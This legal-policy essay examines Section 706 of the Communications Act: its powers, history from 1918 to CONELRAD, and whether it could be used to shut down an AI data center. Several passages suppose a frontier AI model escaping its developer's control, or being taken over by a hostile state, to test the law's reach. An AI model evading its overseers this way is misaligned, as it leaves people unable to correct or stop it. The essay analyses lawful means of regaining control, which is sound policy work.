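# Section 706 of the Communications Act: wartime communications powers and AI emergencies

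## What Section 706 allows the President to do

Section 706 of the United States Communications Act of 1934 covers war and national emergency. It lets the President give chosen messages priority over other traffic, suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, the agency that regulates radio, telephone and cable), and close private communications facilities or place them under a government department. Congress wrote the text in stages until 1951, with telegraphs, telephones and radio stations in mind. No President is known to have used it against the internet or an AI system.

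Section 706 comes up in discussions of AI because it is unclear which existing law a President could use to stop an AI system quickly if the company running it could not or would not act. The situation people usually have in mind is loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses on a six-rung ladder, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the electricity grid. It concludes that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that the legal authorities for the rung just below, compelled disconnection from the network, are "ill-suited, untested, or both". Section 706 belongs on that lower rung because it is a power to close communications facilities.

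In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), called this an awkward use of an export law and proposed a statute under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a dangerous AI system to slow down or shut down. Without such a statute, lawyers have to look for authority in older ones, as the Institute for Law & AI did in its 2024 memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (frontier models being the most capable ones at a given time). The institute placed Section 706(c) among the less promising options and thought the government unlikely to use it.

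Lawyers refer to this provision as both section 606 and section 706. It was section 606 of the 1934 Act until an act of October 1984 renumbered it section 706, but its place in the U.S. Code is still 47 U.S.C. 606. A different section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (47 U.S.C. 1302), concerns the spread of broadband. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit the emergency power, includes a footnote distinguishing the two. The footnote is useful because the 1996 section is in constant use. For example, the FCC's new "Section 706 Report", covered in the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* (2026), is about how many Americans can get fast internet service.

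### Three powers and three triggers

The official text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, has subsections (a) to (h). The powers to give orders to private companies are in (a), (c) and (d).

| | (a) Priority messages | (c) Radio stations and certain devices | (d) Wire facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war in progress in which the United States is engaged | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency; or the aim of preserving US neutrality | A proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States |
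| Finding by the President | Necessary for the national defense and security | Necessary in the interest of national security or defense | Necessary in the interest of the national security and defense |
| Possible orders | Priority for messages the President judges essential | Suspension or amendment of FCC rules; closure; removal of equipment; takeover | Suspension or amendment of FCC rules; closure; removal of equipment; takeover |
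| Against whom | Carriers subject to the Act | Radio stations, and devices that emit between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and could aid navigation beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| End | With the war, or earlier if the President withdraws the order | No date in the section | Six months after the war or threat ends, or an earlier date that Congress sets by concurrent resolution |

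Subsection (a) is the mildest of these and includes no power to shut anything down. It lets the President order carriers, the companies that carry other people's communications for hire, to give certain messages priority. The President can issue these orders directly, through a person he or she designates, or through the FCC. A carrier that obeys is immune from civil and criminal liability for giving those messages priority.

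Subsection (b), which also applies only in wartime, makes it unlawful to obstruct interstate or foreign communication by physical force or threats of force. It allows the President to use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. The subsection does not affect two labor provisions of the Clayton Act of 1914. A cyberattack would not clearly fall under the subsection, because it covers only obstruction by physical force or threats of force.

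Subsections (c) and (d) allow the President to order closures and takeovers. A closure order makes a station, device or facility stop operating. A takeover lets a government department use or control it, with payment to the owner. Under both subsections, the President must normally first issue a proclamation, a formal declaration that the war, threat or emergency exists. President Obama's Executive Order 13618 delegated much of the work that follows to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the President must still make the proclamations and findings.

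Popular accounts tend to confuse the conditions that trigger these powers. *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, a 2020 Brookings commentary by former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, treated "the interest of the national security" as all a President needs to close telephone and internet networks. Subsection (d) does require that finding, but the President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. According to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026), the writer David Frum warned that the President "could take over the internet" and mentioned the power to take over radio stations during a hurricane and tell people where to find safety. A hurricane is a fair example for radio, because (c) covers disasters, but it would not be enough to close a telephone exchange or an undersea cable under (d).

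It is hard to say how much protection that gives, because the section does not define a threat of war and the President alone makes the proclamation. The difference still matters for AI, because a system that escaped its developer's control with no foreign state behind it could plausibly be a "national emergency" under (c). Calling it a threat of war would be much harder to justify.

Subsection (c) is looser than (d) in other ways too. A "war" under (c) need not involve the United States, and on a literal reading the neutrality ground does not depend on a proclamation. Under (c), the President may suspend FCC rules for any device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation, but may close or take over only radio stations and the narrower class of devices in the table. It is unsettled whether a server belongs to that class.

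### Payment, limits and penalties

Subsection (e) requires the President to determine just compensation for a takeover and certify the amount to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and can sue the United States for the rest of the just compensation. If the President certified $100 million and a court later put just compensation at $140 million, the owner would get $75 million first and $65 million after the lawsuit.

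The compensation formula in subsection (e) applies to "use or control", so an owner whose facility the President only closes gets nothing under it and would have to argue that the closure was a taking under the Fifth Amendment. As the text is written, shutting a network is therefore cheaper for the government than running it. A bill summarized by Rep. Eshoo's office would address this gap by making the government compensate both providers and their customers for any shutdown.

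Subsection (f) leaves state taxes and police regulations in place, except where they affect government messages or a communications company's issue of stocks and bonds. Subsection (g) limits the President more directly. The President may not amend FCC rules in ways that the FCC itself could not lawfully amend them, and no action under (d) may remain in effect after the authority for it expires. The first limit applies only to changes in the rules, not to an order that closes a station or takes it over.

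Anyone who willfully disobeys an order commits a crime under (h). An individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. For a person who acts with intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, the maximum rises to $20,000, 20 years in prison, or both. These amounts date from 1951, and a general federal sentencing statute (18 U.S.C. 3571) now allows courts to exceed them. Even so, the fines are small for the companies that run large AI models, and a large firm that resisted an order under Section 706 would have more to fear from the prosecution of its executives. By comparison, the bill that Lieu and his co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran introduced would penalize a company that ignored a shutdown order by up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call.

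### How an emergency begins and ends

Subsection (c) mentions national emergencies without defining them or giving a procedure for declaring one. The procedure comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which the President declares the emergency by proclamation, sends the proclamation to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register, and names the statutes whose powers the administration intends to use. The administration must report its emergency spending to Congress every six months. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

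This gives (c) an end date, which its own text lacks, but a President can postpone it by renewing the emergency each year. The 1976 Act doesn't define "national emergency" either, as LawAI points out, and Presidents have not set a high threshold for declaring one. By the memo's count, they had declared 71 emergencies under the Act, 65 of them relying solely or mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most economic sanctions.

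The 1976 procedure fits subsection (d) less well, because the words "national emergency" do not appear there. Subsection (d) has its own checks, which are the six-month limit and Congress's power to set an earlier end by a concurrent resolution passed by both houses. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), presented this power as a safeguard and noted that such a resolution "need not be sent to the President for his approval".

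This safeguard is now in doubt because a concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the President. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule a deportation decision. The Court reasoned that Congress is legislating when it changes people's legal rights and duties, and that the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and then go to the President. Weeks later, the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a lower-court decision against a legislative veto that required both houses. Congress responded in 1985 by amending the National Emergencies Act, which had also relied on concurrent resolutions, to require a joint resolution, but it never made the same change to Section 706.

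If a court struck out the concurrent resolution provision, the President's power would probably survive. The Communications Act's separability clause, 47 U.S.C. 608, keeps the rest of the Act in force if one provision is held invalid. As Frum wrote, the general result of the 1983 ruling was to remove Congress's veto and leave the powers with the President. To end a wire closure early against the President's wishes, Congress would need to pass a statute and override the President's veto with two-thirds of each house.

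The six-month limit does not have this problem, but it starts only when the war or threat ends, and the section does not specify who decides that a threat has ended. Congress once did so by ordinary statute. An act of July 25, 1947 set that day as the end, for the purposes of this section, of the declared wars and of the emergencies that President Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1939 and 1941. Congress can still do this under *Chadha* if the President signs the bill or Congress has the votes to override a veto.

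### How the text came about

The section's history helps explain its uneven triggers. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* traces the whole section to the Radio Act of 1912, which mainly worked by requiring licenses for radio, then meaning wireless telegraphy. Every license had to provide that the President could close or take over the station "in time of war or public peril or disaster" (U.S. Statutes at Large), so the radio power has covered disasters from the start. President Wilson used this power in the First World War, and in 1918 Congress added a temporary power over telegraph and telephone lines, which later lapsed.

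Congress replaced the 1912 law, which had proved inadequate for voice and music broadcasting, with the Radio Act of 1927. According to the U.S. Code notes, section 6 of that Act, on government control of stations in a national emergency, was the forerunner of today's subsection (c), and section 7 was the forerunner of the compensation rule. The Communications Act of 1934 brought radio and wire regulation, until then divided among several agencies, under the new FCC. Its war powers section let the President give messages priority on both radio and wire networks, but close or take over only radio stations.

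That gap became urgent in December 1941. The House committee's report is dated December 18, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The committee wrote that wire and radio circuits were "inextricably linked" and that each could stand in for the other, so controlling only one would not be effective. It was also concerned about speed, because the Army or Navy could not stop to negotiate contracts with each of the country's several thousand independent telephone companies and with the firms in other businesses that owned long private lines. The committee denied that any agency planned to take over communications in general and said that it expected the large companies to cooperate.

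The bill became law on January 26, 1942, as the present subsection (d). The committee described it as giving the President "in substance the same power" over wire that he already had over radio, but this was true only for war and threatened war. The bill left out disasters and other emergencies, and the committee, writing eleven days into the war, did not explain why. The limits now in (g) were not in the committee's draft, so Congress must have added them later.

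Apart from a renumbering in 1984, the last amendment listed in the U.S. Code dates from October 24, 1951. The older text covered only "stations", but an enemy aircraft can steer by a transmitter even if it carries no messages. Congress therefore extended (c) to emitting devices so that, according to the Code's notes, it would cover all kinds of radio facilities that an enemy might use for navigation. The amendment added the five-mile test, the frequency band and the penalties in (h). It also tightened (c) by requiring the President to deem the action necessary for national security or defense. In the version that the House committee had printed ten years earlier, a President who had issued the proclamation needed no further finding.

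## How the powers have been used since 1918

### Forerunners in the First World War

The federal government first took over private communications on a large scale in the First World War, before Section 706 existed. On April 30, 1917, less than a month after the United States entered the war, President Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to take over the private radio stations that the Navy needed and close the others, according to the order quoted on the hobby website RF Cafe. Opderbeck writes that this nationalized all radio stations under the Navy, which is slightly too broad, because the government did not run the stations it closed.

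The 1912 law did not cover wires, so Wilson first relied on the Constitution and the declaration of war to censor cable, telegraph and telephone lines, starting on April 28, 1917. On July 16, 1918, Congress passed a joint resolution that let the President, in time of war, supervise or take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system. *Radio Laws of the United States* (Udell, 1972) lists it as Public Resolution No. 38.

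Wilson took over the telegraph and telephone systems on August 1, 1918, and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. The companies' own managers and employees kept running the networks, while Burleson controlled policy and prices. The main change customers noticed was in their bills, because he introduced a charge for connecting new telephones and raised long-distance rates. When a state objected, the Supreme Court upheld his power over rates. The companies got their networks back at the end of July 1919, almost nine months after the armistice.

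The takeover is the largest in American communications history, but it is a forerunner of Section 706, not a use of it. The resolution's authority was tied to that war, and a congressional committee report noted that it was no longer in force by 1941.

### The 1941 opinion on messages leaving the country

The lack of a wire power caused difficulty before the United States entered the Second World War. *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), a Justice Department opinion by Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy, considers whether the President could control messages going abroad. The director of the Office of Government Reports, a White House information office, received it in June 1941, three weeks after President Roosevelt proclaimed an unlimited national emergency.

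For radio, Fahy reasoned that because subsection (c) let the President take over stations, it also let him control a station just enough to stop any message, or part of a message, that would harm national security or foreign policy. Two other sections of the Communications Act seemed to conflict with this. Section 605 prohibited anyone from intercepting and disclosing a message without the sender's permission, and the Supreme Court had already applied it to government wiretaps. Section 326 prohibited the FCC from censoring radio. Fahy thought the President could act "notwithstanding these provisions", but he did not explain why, and he left open whether prosecutors could use what the government learned this way as evidence.

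Fahy found no comparable statute for cables. He believed that the President, as Commander in Chief, could still control them through the Army or Navy, and he cited Wilson's censorship order of April 1917 as a precedent. He recommended legislation to remove any doubt. Congress gave the President power over wire communications seven months later, after Pearl Harbor.

The opinion shows how far a government lawyer was willing to stretch subsection (c) in an emergency short of war. But it is not a court ruling, and only one sentence covers its central step, from taking over a station to filtering what the station sends.

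### December 1941

The first wartime shutdowns came before Roosevelt had delegated any power under Section 706. On the evening of December 8, 1941, stations in California, Washington, Oregon and Idaho went off the air. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1941) attributed this to an Army order and reported fears that enemy aircraft would use the transmitters as homing beacons. For the first hours, stations could broadcast one minute of news every 15 minutes. Normal service returned shortly after noon the next day, after nineteen and a half hours of complete or partial silence. More interruptions followed that week.

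The Army chose one powerful station in each area, and every other station had to keep a receiver tuned to it. In the San Francisco area, that station was KPO. When KPO announced an air raid warning and shut down, the others shut down too, and they could return to the air only when KPO did.

Also on December 8, the FCC stopped ordinary amateur radio with Order No. 87, citing the state of war and the needs of national defense. At the same time, it announced a way for amateur stations essential to defense to return to the air. *War Comes* (1942), in the amateur radio magazine QST, reprinted the order.

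On December 10, Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964, which expressly relied on Section 706. It gave the President's powers under that section to the Defense Communications Board, which Roosevelt had set up in September 1940 to plan for such a war. The Board could give chosen messages priority on radio and wire, and name individual radio stations or whole classes of them for use, control, inspection or closure by the Army, the Navy or another agency. Roosevelt added restraints that are not in the statute. The Board could act against a station only when this was essential to defense and the conduct of the war, and it had to avoid disrupting industry and civilian morale as far as possible. Owners and employees would keep running their stations as usual unless the Board decided otherwise.

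The order nevertheless worried broadcasters, because Roosevelt had written in its preamble that the government needed to take over "certain radio stations". James Lawrence Fly, who chaired both the FCC and the Board, told them that the order was procedural and that nobody contemplated a general takeover of private radio. The White House had other ways to manage what broadcasters said about the war. According to Broadcasting, all news of the attack released in Washington passed through Stephen Early, the President's press secretary, and the networks censored themselves at the request of the Army and Navy. Commercial broadcasting did stay in private hands throughout the war.

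Subsection (c) calls for a proclamation by the President, but Roosevelt's order cited Congress's declaration of war against Japan rather than a proclamation. His earlier emergency proclamations were still in effect and might have been enough. President Truman's 1951 order is a better example of how to satisfy the formal conditions.

### The Board of War Communications

The Board soon used the powers Roosevelt had given it to place all coastal and marine relay stations, which handled traffic with ships, under the Navy. The order, which the newsletter Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942) printed in its March 3 issue, let the Secretary of the Navy use, control or close any of these stations as he thought necessary. The Board cited Executive Order 8964 as its authority, so this was a use of subsection (c).

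Congress had added subsection (d), which covers wires, in January. On March 6, Roosevelt issued *Executive Order 9089* (1942), which gave the Board the same powers over wire facilities in almost the same words. In June, he renamed the Board the Board of War Communications through *Executive Order 9183* (1942).

The clearest closure on record involved a foreign company. On May 1, 1942, the Board designated the French Telegraph Cable Company's facilities in the continental United States for closure, according to the FCC's *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1945). Germany then occupied much of France. The Board cancelled the order on January 25, 1945, five months after the liberation of Paris. The order presumably rested on subsection (d), since the company ran cables.

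Another closure order, No. 8, applied to radiotelegraph circuits, which sent telegrams by radio. In November 1944 the Board exempted the circuits that Globe Wireless ran between New York and San Francisco.

Much of the Board's other work was more mundane. It set priorities for telephone calls and telegrams, and the FCC looked into complaints that people were abusing those priorities. It limited international radiotelephone calls. It prohibited telegrams of congratulation, presumably to free the lines for essential traffic, but in May 1945 relaxed the rule for messages to and from members of the armed forces. It also stopped telegraph companies from offering services other than telegrams, but in June 1945 let them help with shopping orders from overseas.

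The Board cost very little to run because it had no paid staff and no budget. Its members came from the FCC, the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the Treasury, and committees staffed by those agencies and by industry and labor did the work. The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications* confirms that the Board "directed the closing of stations and facilities". On August 16, 1945, two days after President Truman announced Japan's surrender, the Board cancelled most of its remaining orders at once. Truman abolished the Board and revoked both of Roosevelt's delegations on February 24, 1947, ending an episode that had lasted just over five years.

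The Board is the best evidence of how Section 706 works in practice. It had been planning for more than a year before the war, and it worked through committees that included industry representatives, with companies that mostly wanted to cooperate. In an AI emergency, companies might be unwilling to cooperate, and the government might have less than a year to plan.

### CONELRAD

The idea of silencing transmitters to confuse enemy aircraft returned with the Cold War. An aircraft with a radio direction finder can follow a broadcasting station's signal toward its known location, and with signals from two or more stations the crew can work out their own position. A large city's stations, broadcasting around the clock, would therefore have helped Soviet bombers find it. But switching off every station would have left the public without instructions during an attack.

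On December 10, 1951, ten years to the day after Roosevelt's order, President Truman issued *Executive Order 10312* (Truman Library), citing the newly amended subsection (c) and the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, during the Korean War. He delegated the power to the FCC, but only so far as the FCC needed it to prepare and carry out plans to make radio signals less useful for navigation during an attack or when one was imminent.

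The FCC got no authority over program content and could not take over a station or remove its equipment. Its plans needed the agreement of the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, a civilian planning body. The FCC also had to let stations return to normal as soon as national security allowed.

The resulting system was CONELRAD, short for Control of Electromagnetic Radiation. In an alert, television, FM and most AM stations would go off the air after telling listeners where to tune. Selected AM stations would move to 640 or 1240 kilohertz and broadcast civil defense information. Stations in the same area would take turns transmitting for short periods. Listeners would hear a more or less continuous program, but the source of the signal would keep changing, so a navigator using a direction finder could not get a steady bearing. Radio makers marked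 the two frequencies on the dial with small triangles.

CONELRAD was a more elaborate version of what the Army had improvised on the West Coast. In December 1941, *Broadcasting* reported that officials were already studying a British system for "de-homing" signals. The system scrambled station assignments and varied the stations' power so that fewer would need to go silent.

Stations practiced the procedure in drills, but no attack came. By the early 1960s the main threat was the long-range ballistic missile, which steers by its own instruments and doesn't need a radio station's signal. In 1963 the government replaced CONELRAD with the Emergency Broadcast System, which was meant to keep stations broadcasting to the public. President Nixon revoked the Truman order that had created CONELRAD in 1969.

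### Standby powers since the 1960s

After CONELRAD, Section 706 was mainly part of plans for continuing to govern after a nuclear attack. Nixon's Executive Order 11490, which replaced Truman's order, assigned emergency duties to civilian departments, with continuity of government as a stated aim. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a separate 1957 order, as later amended, delegated communications authority to the Director of the Office of Telecommunications Policy until President Carter revoked the order in 1978.

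In 1984, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12472, which made the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responsible for directing the President's war powers over communications if the President activated them. The order also reorganized the National Communications System, a group of federal agencies that had planned for government communications in a crisis since 1963.

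President Obama replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 13618 in July 2012. He abolished the National Communications System and divided its duties among a new interagency committee and several departments, but the delegation under Section 706 stayed with the same White House office. The delegation covers subsections (a) and (c) to (e), and it is still current in the U.S. Code text that the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026.

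Roosevelt's order put the powers into operation, and the Board could start closing stations the same day. Obama's order leaves them dormant until a President acts, a difference that accounts of it as an emergency seizure of the internet tend to miss. His order settles in advance who would do the work, which could save some hours in an emergency, but not how that person would identify the right facility or what order to send to whom.

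### The internet "kill switch" dispute

Section 706 became a public controversy indirectly, through debate over two cybersecurity bills. In 2009 Senator Rockefeller introduced a bill with emergency powers that critics called an internet "kill switch". In June 2010 Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which also contained broad emergency powers and met the same criticism.

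The sponsors replied that the President already had such a power. According to Opderbeck, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs read Section 706, in a 2010 report, as letting the President take over wire communications and, if he chose, "shut a network down". The committee complained that the old law was too blunt. It was unsure whether the President could order something less drastic, such as blocking one known piece of malicious traffic, or could give orders to a company outside communications, such as an electricity producer. The sponsors could therefore present their bill as a clarification and, in practice, a limit.

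This was a convenient argument for senators under attack over a kill switch, and a committee's understanding of an old statute does not bind a court. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the 1941 opinion, in which Fahy assumed that the power to take over a radio station included the smaller power to stop a single message. The Senate committee was not sure that a President who could shut down a network could also block a single threat. A President who wanted to cut off one AI system and leave everyone else on the network connected would need Fahy's assumption to be correct.

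The dispute intensified after Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access in January 2011, which gave the law review note *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011) its title. By February 2012 Lieberman and his colleagues had a new bill without an express shutdown power, and Congress was instead arguing about information disclosure and security requirements for industry. Opderbeck called the removal "something of a ruse", because many policymakers had by then accepted that the 1934 Act already gave the President that power.

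His own article is the fullest legal history of the section, and also covers the executive orders of the Cold War and the years after September 11. He treats the shutdown power as an open question and wants Congress to define and limit it. He fears that a major cyber incident would otherwise bring back the military control of communications of the First World War. Laura West, in an article on Georgetown Law's national security site, also thinks scholars have been too quick to assume that Section 706 lets the President shut down the internet. But she argues that existing law is "wholly inadequate" if the government has to isolate or shut down computers or parts of the internet during a massive cyberattack.

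### What would be unprecedented

Presidents have rarely invoked subsection (c). Roosevelt did so in 1941, and the Board used it the following year to put coastal stations under the Navy. Truman invoked it again in 1951. His order is the weaker example because it authorized plans for an attack that never happened, but it shows a President using the subsection in a proclaimed emergency without a declared war. LawAI's 2024 memo was therefore wrong to say that the subsection "has never been utilized". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) was more careful and called the war powers provision "rarely (if ever) invoked".

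LawAI is correct in its narrower claim that using the Act's emergency powers to control AI would be completely unprecedented. The stations and cables the Board dealt with existed to carry messages. Truman's order covered "devices" as well as stations, but only those suitable for navigation, and only to keep them from guiding an attacker. No known order under Section 706 has targeted a computer, a data center or an internet provider.

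The section also has no known use without a foreign enemy. Even in 1951 the danger was a military attack from abroad, and no President is known to have relied on the words "public peril or disaster" alone to close a station under this section. No closure or takeover under it is known since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. A President who used subsection (c) against an escaped AI system with no hostile state behind it would have no known precedent on any of these points.

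## Whether the law reaches AI models and data centers

Without precedent, a President's lawyers would have to argue from the text of the statute. Suppose a frontier model has escaped its developer's control while running in a Virginia data center. No foreign state is involved. The President proclaims a national emergency and orders the data center to close. The building holds thousands of servers, optical fiber connects it to the internet, the staff use Wi-Fi, and a satellite dish provides a backup link.

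Section 706 does not contain the words "computer", "data" or "software". To justify an order covering a data center, lawyers would have to show that the center fits a category the section names, such as a radio station, a device that emits radio waves or a facility for wire communication.

### The data center as a "device"

Subsection (c) is the only closure power available in an emergency short of war. LawAI argued that the word "device" could cover most of the computers, servers and data centers that companies use to build and run AI models. Under that reading, a President could close or seize networked computers that run "AI systems capable of aiding navigation". The argument takes the subsection literally, since computers emit electromagnetic radiation in the range it specifies and people can use them to navigate.

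LawAI thought such use unlikely because it was unclear whether courts would accept this reading. But its memo was considering a licensing program that would require companies to get the government's permission to create or release frontier models. Ordering one data center to close for a few days would be a much narrower use of the statute, so LawAI's doubts apply less strongly. The servers would still have to be capable of emitting radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

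The emission test is easy to meet because it depends only on what a device is capable of emitting. A server's processor runs at a few gigahertz and leaks faint radio noise at similar frequencies, even without an antenna. LawAI noted that some data centers might fall outside the subsection because they send and receive data through optical fiber. The light in a fiber has a frequency of around 190,000 GHz, some 1,900 times the upper limit, but the electronics at each end of the fiber also leak radio noise.

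The navigation test is much harder to meet. LawAI's reading seems to depend on what the software can do, so a model that can plot a course would count as a navigational aid. That reading would also cover every smartphone and most office computers. The words "beyond five miles" also fit software badly, because a route planner has no range. They make sense for a radio signal, which a navigator can pick up at some distances and not at others. Congress added the test in 1951 out of concern about transmitters that could guide enemy aircraft. FCC rules keep a server's radio noise so weak that engineers measure it from 3 or 10 meters away, so it could not guide anyone from five miles away. The servers are therefore probably outside the closure power in (c).

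The President has a stronger case for closing the satellite dish, because (c) also lets him close "any station for radio communication", with no navigation test. Frederick Joyce, the telecommunications lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary, believes the President could shut down every licensed mobile network in the country. If Joyce is right, the President could also close one dish on a roof. But closing it would achieve very little, because the servers would keep running and the model's traffic would continue over the fiber. Closing the Wi-Fi as well would mainly hamper the staff trying to regain control.

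The government could argue that the radio power covers an entire data center, because the Act's definition of radio communication includes facilities and services "incidental" to the transmission and many people reach AI models from their phones. But almost every online business has customers on phones, so this reading would extend the radio power to nearly everything that subsection (d) covers, without the threat of war that (d) requires.

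Subsection (c) also lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for any emitting device, again with no navigation test. A President could try to tighten the limits on radio noise until the data center could not comply. But subsection (g) allows only amendments that the FCC itself could lawfully make. The FCC's noise limits exist to protect radio reception, so a noise rule written to switch off an AI model would be hard to defend.

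### The data center as a wire facility

Subsection (d) has no frequency range or navigation test, but the President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Subsection (d) therefore does not apply in the example so far. Suppose instead that agents of a hostile government have taken control of the model and are using it to attack American power companies, and that the President proclaims a threat of war. The order is then valid if the data center is a "facility or station for wire communication".

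The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), defines wire communication as the "transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by "wire, cable, or other like connection" between the points of origin and reception. The definition also covers "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission", including the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications.

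The government would point out that a user's question reaches the data center, and the answer leaves it, as signals in a cable. The servers receive and deliver communications, and the definition mentions both activities. Arguing that it is not a telephone company would not help the owner, because subsection (d) is not limited to carriers. The House committee that proposed the wire power in 1941 wanted it to cover private lines owned by firms in other businesses. Under the U.S. Code, the Act as a whole also applies to "all persons engaged within the United States in such communication".

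The owner would reply that a data center is a customer at the end of the line. Communications begin and end there, but the definition covers the transmission in between and whatever serves it. A data center's transmission is more naturally seen as incidental to its computing than the reverse. A hospital also sends and receives signals by cable, but nobody would call it a facility for wire communication. If computing counts as incidental to transmission, a President who proclaimed a threat of war could close almost any workplace in the country.

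The owner could also cite the definition of "information service" that Congress added in 1996, which was decisive in the Sixth Circuit's net neutrality case, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). An information service gives people a way to create, store, process or retrieve information, among other things, by means of telecommunications. That describes an online AI model well, and it treats telecommunications as the means by which the service reaches people. Congress wrote the definition for ordinary regulation, not for the war powers, so it is only weak evidence of what (d) means.

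The closest court decision is *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), available on FindLaw. The FCC had required new digital televisions, and other devices able to receive digital broadcasts, to recognize a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that would prevent people from redistributing programs. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the rule. It held that the FCC's general authority under the Act covers receiving equipment only while it is receiving a transmission, not afterward.

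By that reasoning, the Act would cover a server while it takes in a question but not while it works out the answer. The comparison is imperfect, because the case was about the FCC's implied powers, not the President's express power to close "any facility". And unlike a television, a busy data center constantly receives and sends signals. The decision would help the owner most if the model were still in training and exchanged little data with the outside world.

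Section 706 covers a data center's fiber connections much more clearly than its computers, because the cables and the equipment that sends and routes signals through them exist to carry communications. Glass fiber is at least an "other like connection", even though Congress wrote those words decades before anyone used fiber for telephone traffic. Once a threat of war has been proclaimed, the President could order the carriers to close their lines to the data center and the owner to close its private ones. No court would have to decide how the law classifies a server. The wording of Section 706 fits this use better than any other in an AI emergency, but the order would isolate the model without switching it off.

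### Slowing the data center's traffic

Subsection (a) does not allow closures, and it applies only during a war, not a threat of war. It might still allow the government to slow a data center's traffic. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who has worked at the FCC, fears that a President could use priority orders to degrade online platforms deemed hostile to national security, or the data centers behind them. He raises this possibility in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Such orders would delay a data center's traffic only if the line were crowded and enough other traffic had priority.

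Priority orders bind only carriers. The FCC decided in 2015 that internet providers were carriers, in 2018 that they were not, and in 2024 that they were again. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions under a doctrine that required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Act without deferring to the FCC and held that broadband providers offer only an information service, so they are not carriers. If a future FCC tried to reverse this, courts would no longer have to defer to its reading.

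The ruling weakens (a) considerably for home internet users, but perhaps less for data centers. It covered mass-market retail service, while large data centers usually lease dedicated lines. A company that sells those lines may still be a carrier for that part of its business, because the Act treats a company as a carrier "only to the extent that it is engaged in providing telecommunications services". The ruling does not affect closures under (c) or (d), which do not depend on who is a carrier.

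### How far courts would defer to the President

If the owner sued, the government would start with the old wartime cases, which Conaty describes as enormously deferential to the President. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), a case over the 1918 takeover of the telephone system, the Supreme Court held that claims that the President had abused a power were "beyond the reach of judicial power". In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, a federal trial court in New York concluded that Congress had put the cable companies' property at the President's disposal "without inquiry as to the specific purposes which he might have in mind". In *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, one of the few decisions on Section 706 itself, the court let the FCC reassign radio bands for defense without the usual public comment, citing the national emergency dating from the Korean War.

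Conaty takes *Dakota Central* to mean that the President has vast authority to define "war", but the passage he quotes is narrower. The Court distinguished "a want of power" from "a mere excess or abuse of discretion in exerting a power given", and only the second was beyond judicial review. Congress had plainly given Wilson power over telephone systems. The owner of the data center would argue that Congress never gave the President power over computers, and courts do decide that kind of question. The old cases would therefore help a President more in defending a doubtful claim of emergency or threat of war than in defending a doubtful reading of "device".

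The leading case against the President is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when it goes against the will of Congress. Under that reasoning, the President's power to cut the fiber would be strong after proclaiming a threat of war but weak in an emergency with no such threat, because Congress left those emergencies out of subsection (d).

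The owner could also invoke the major questions doctrine, the U.S. Supreme Court's rule that powers of vast economic or political significance need clear authorization from Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Six justices held that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs.

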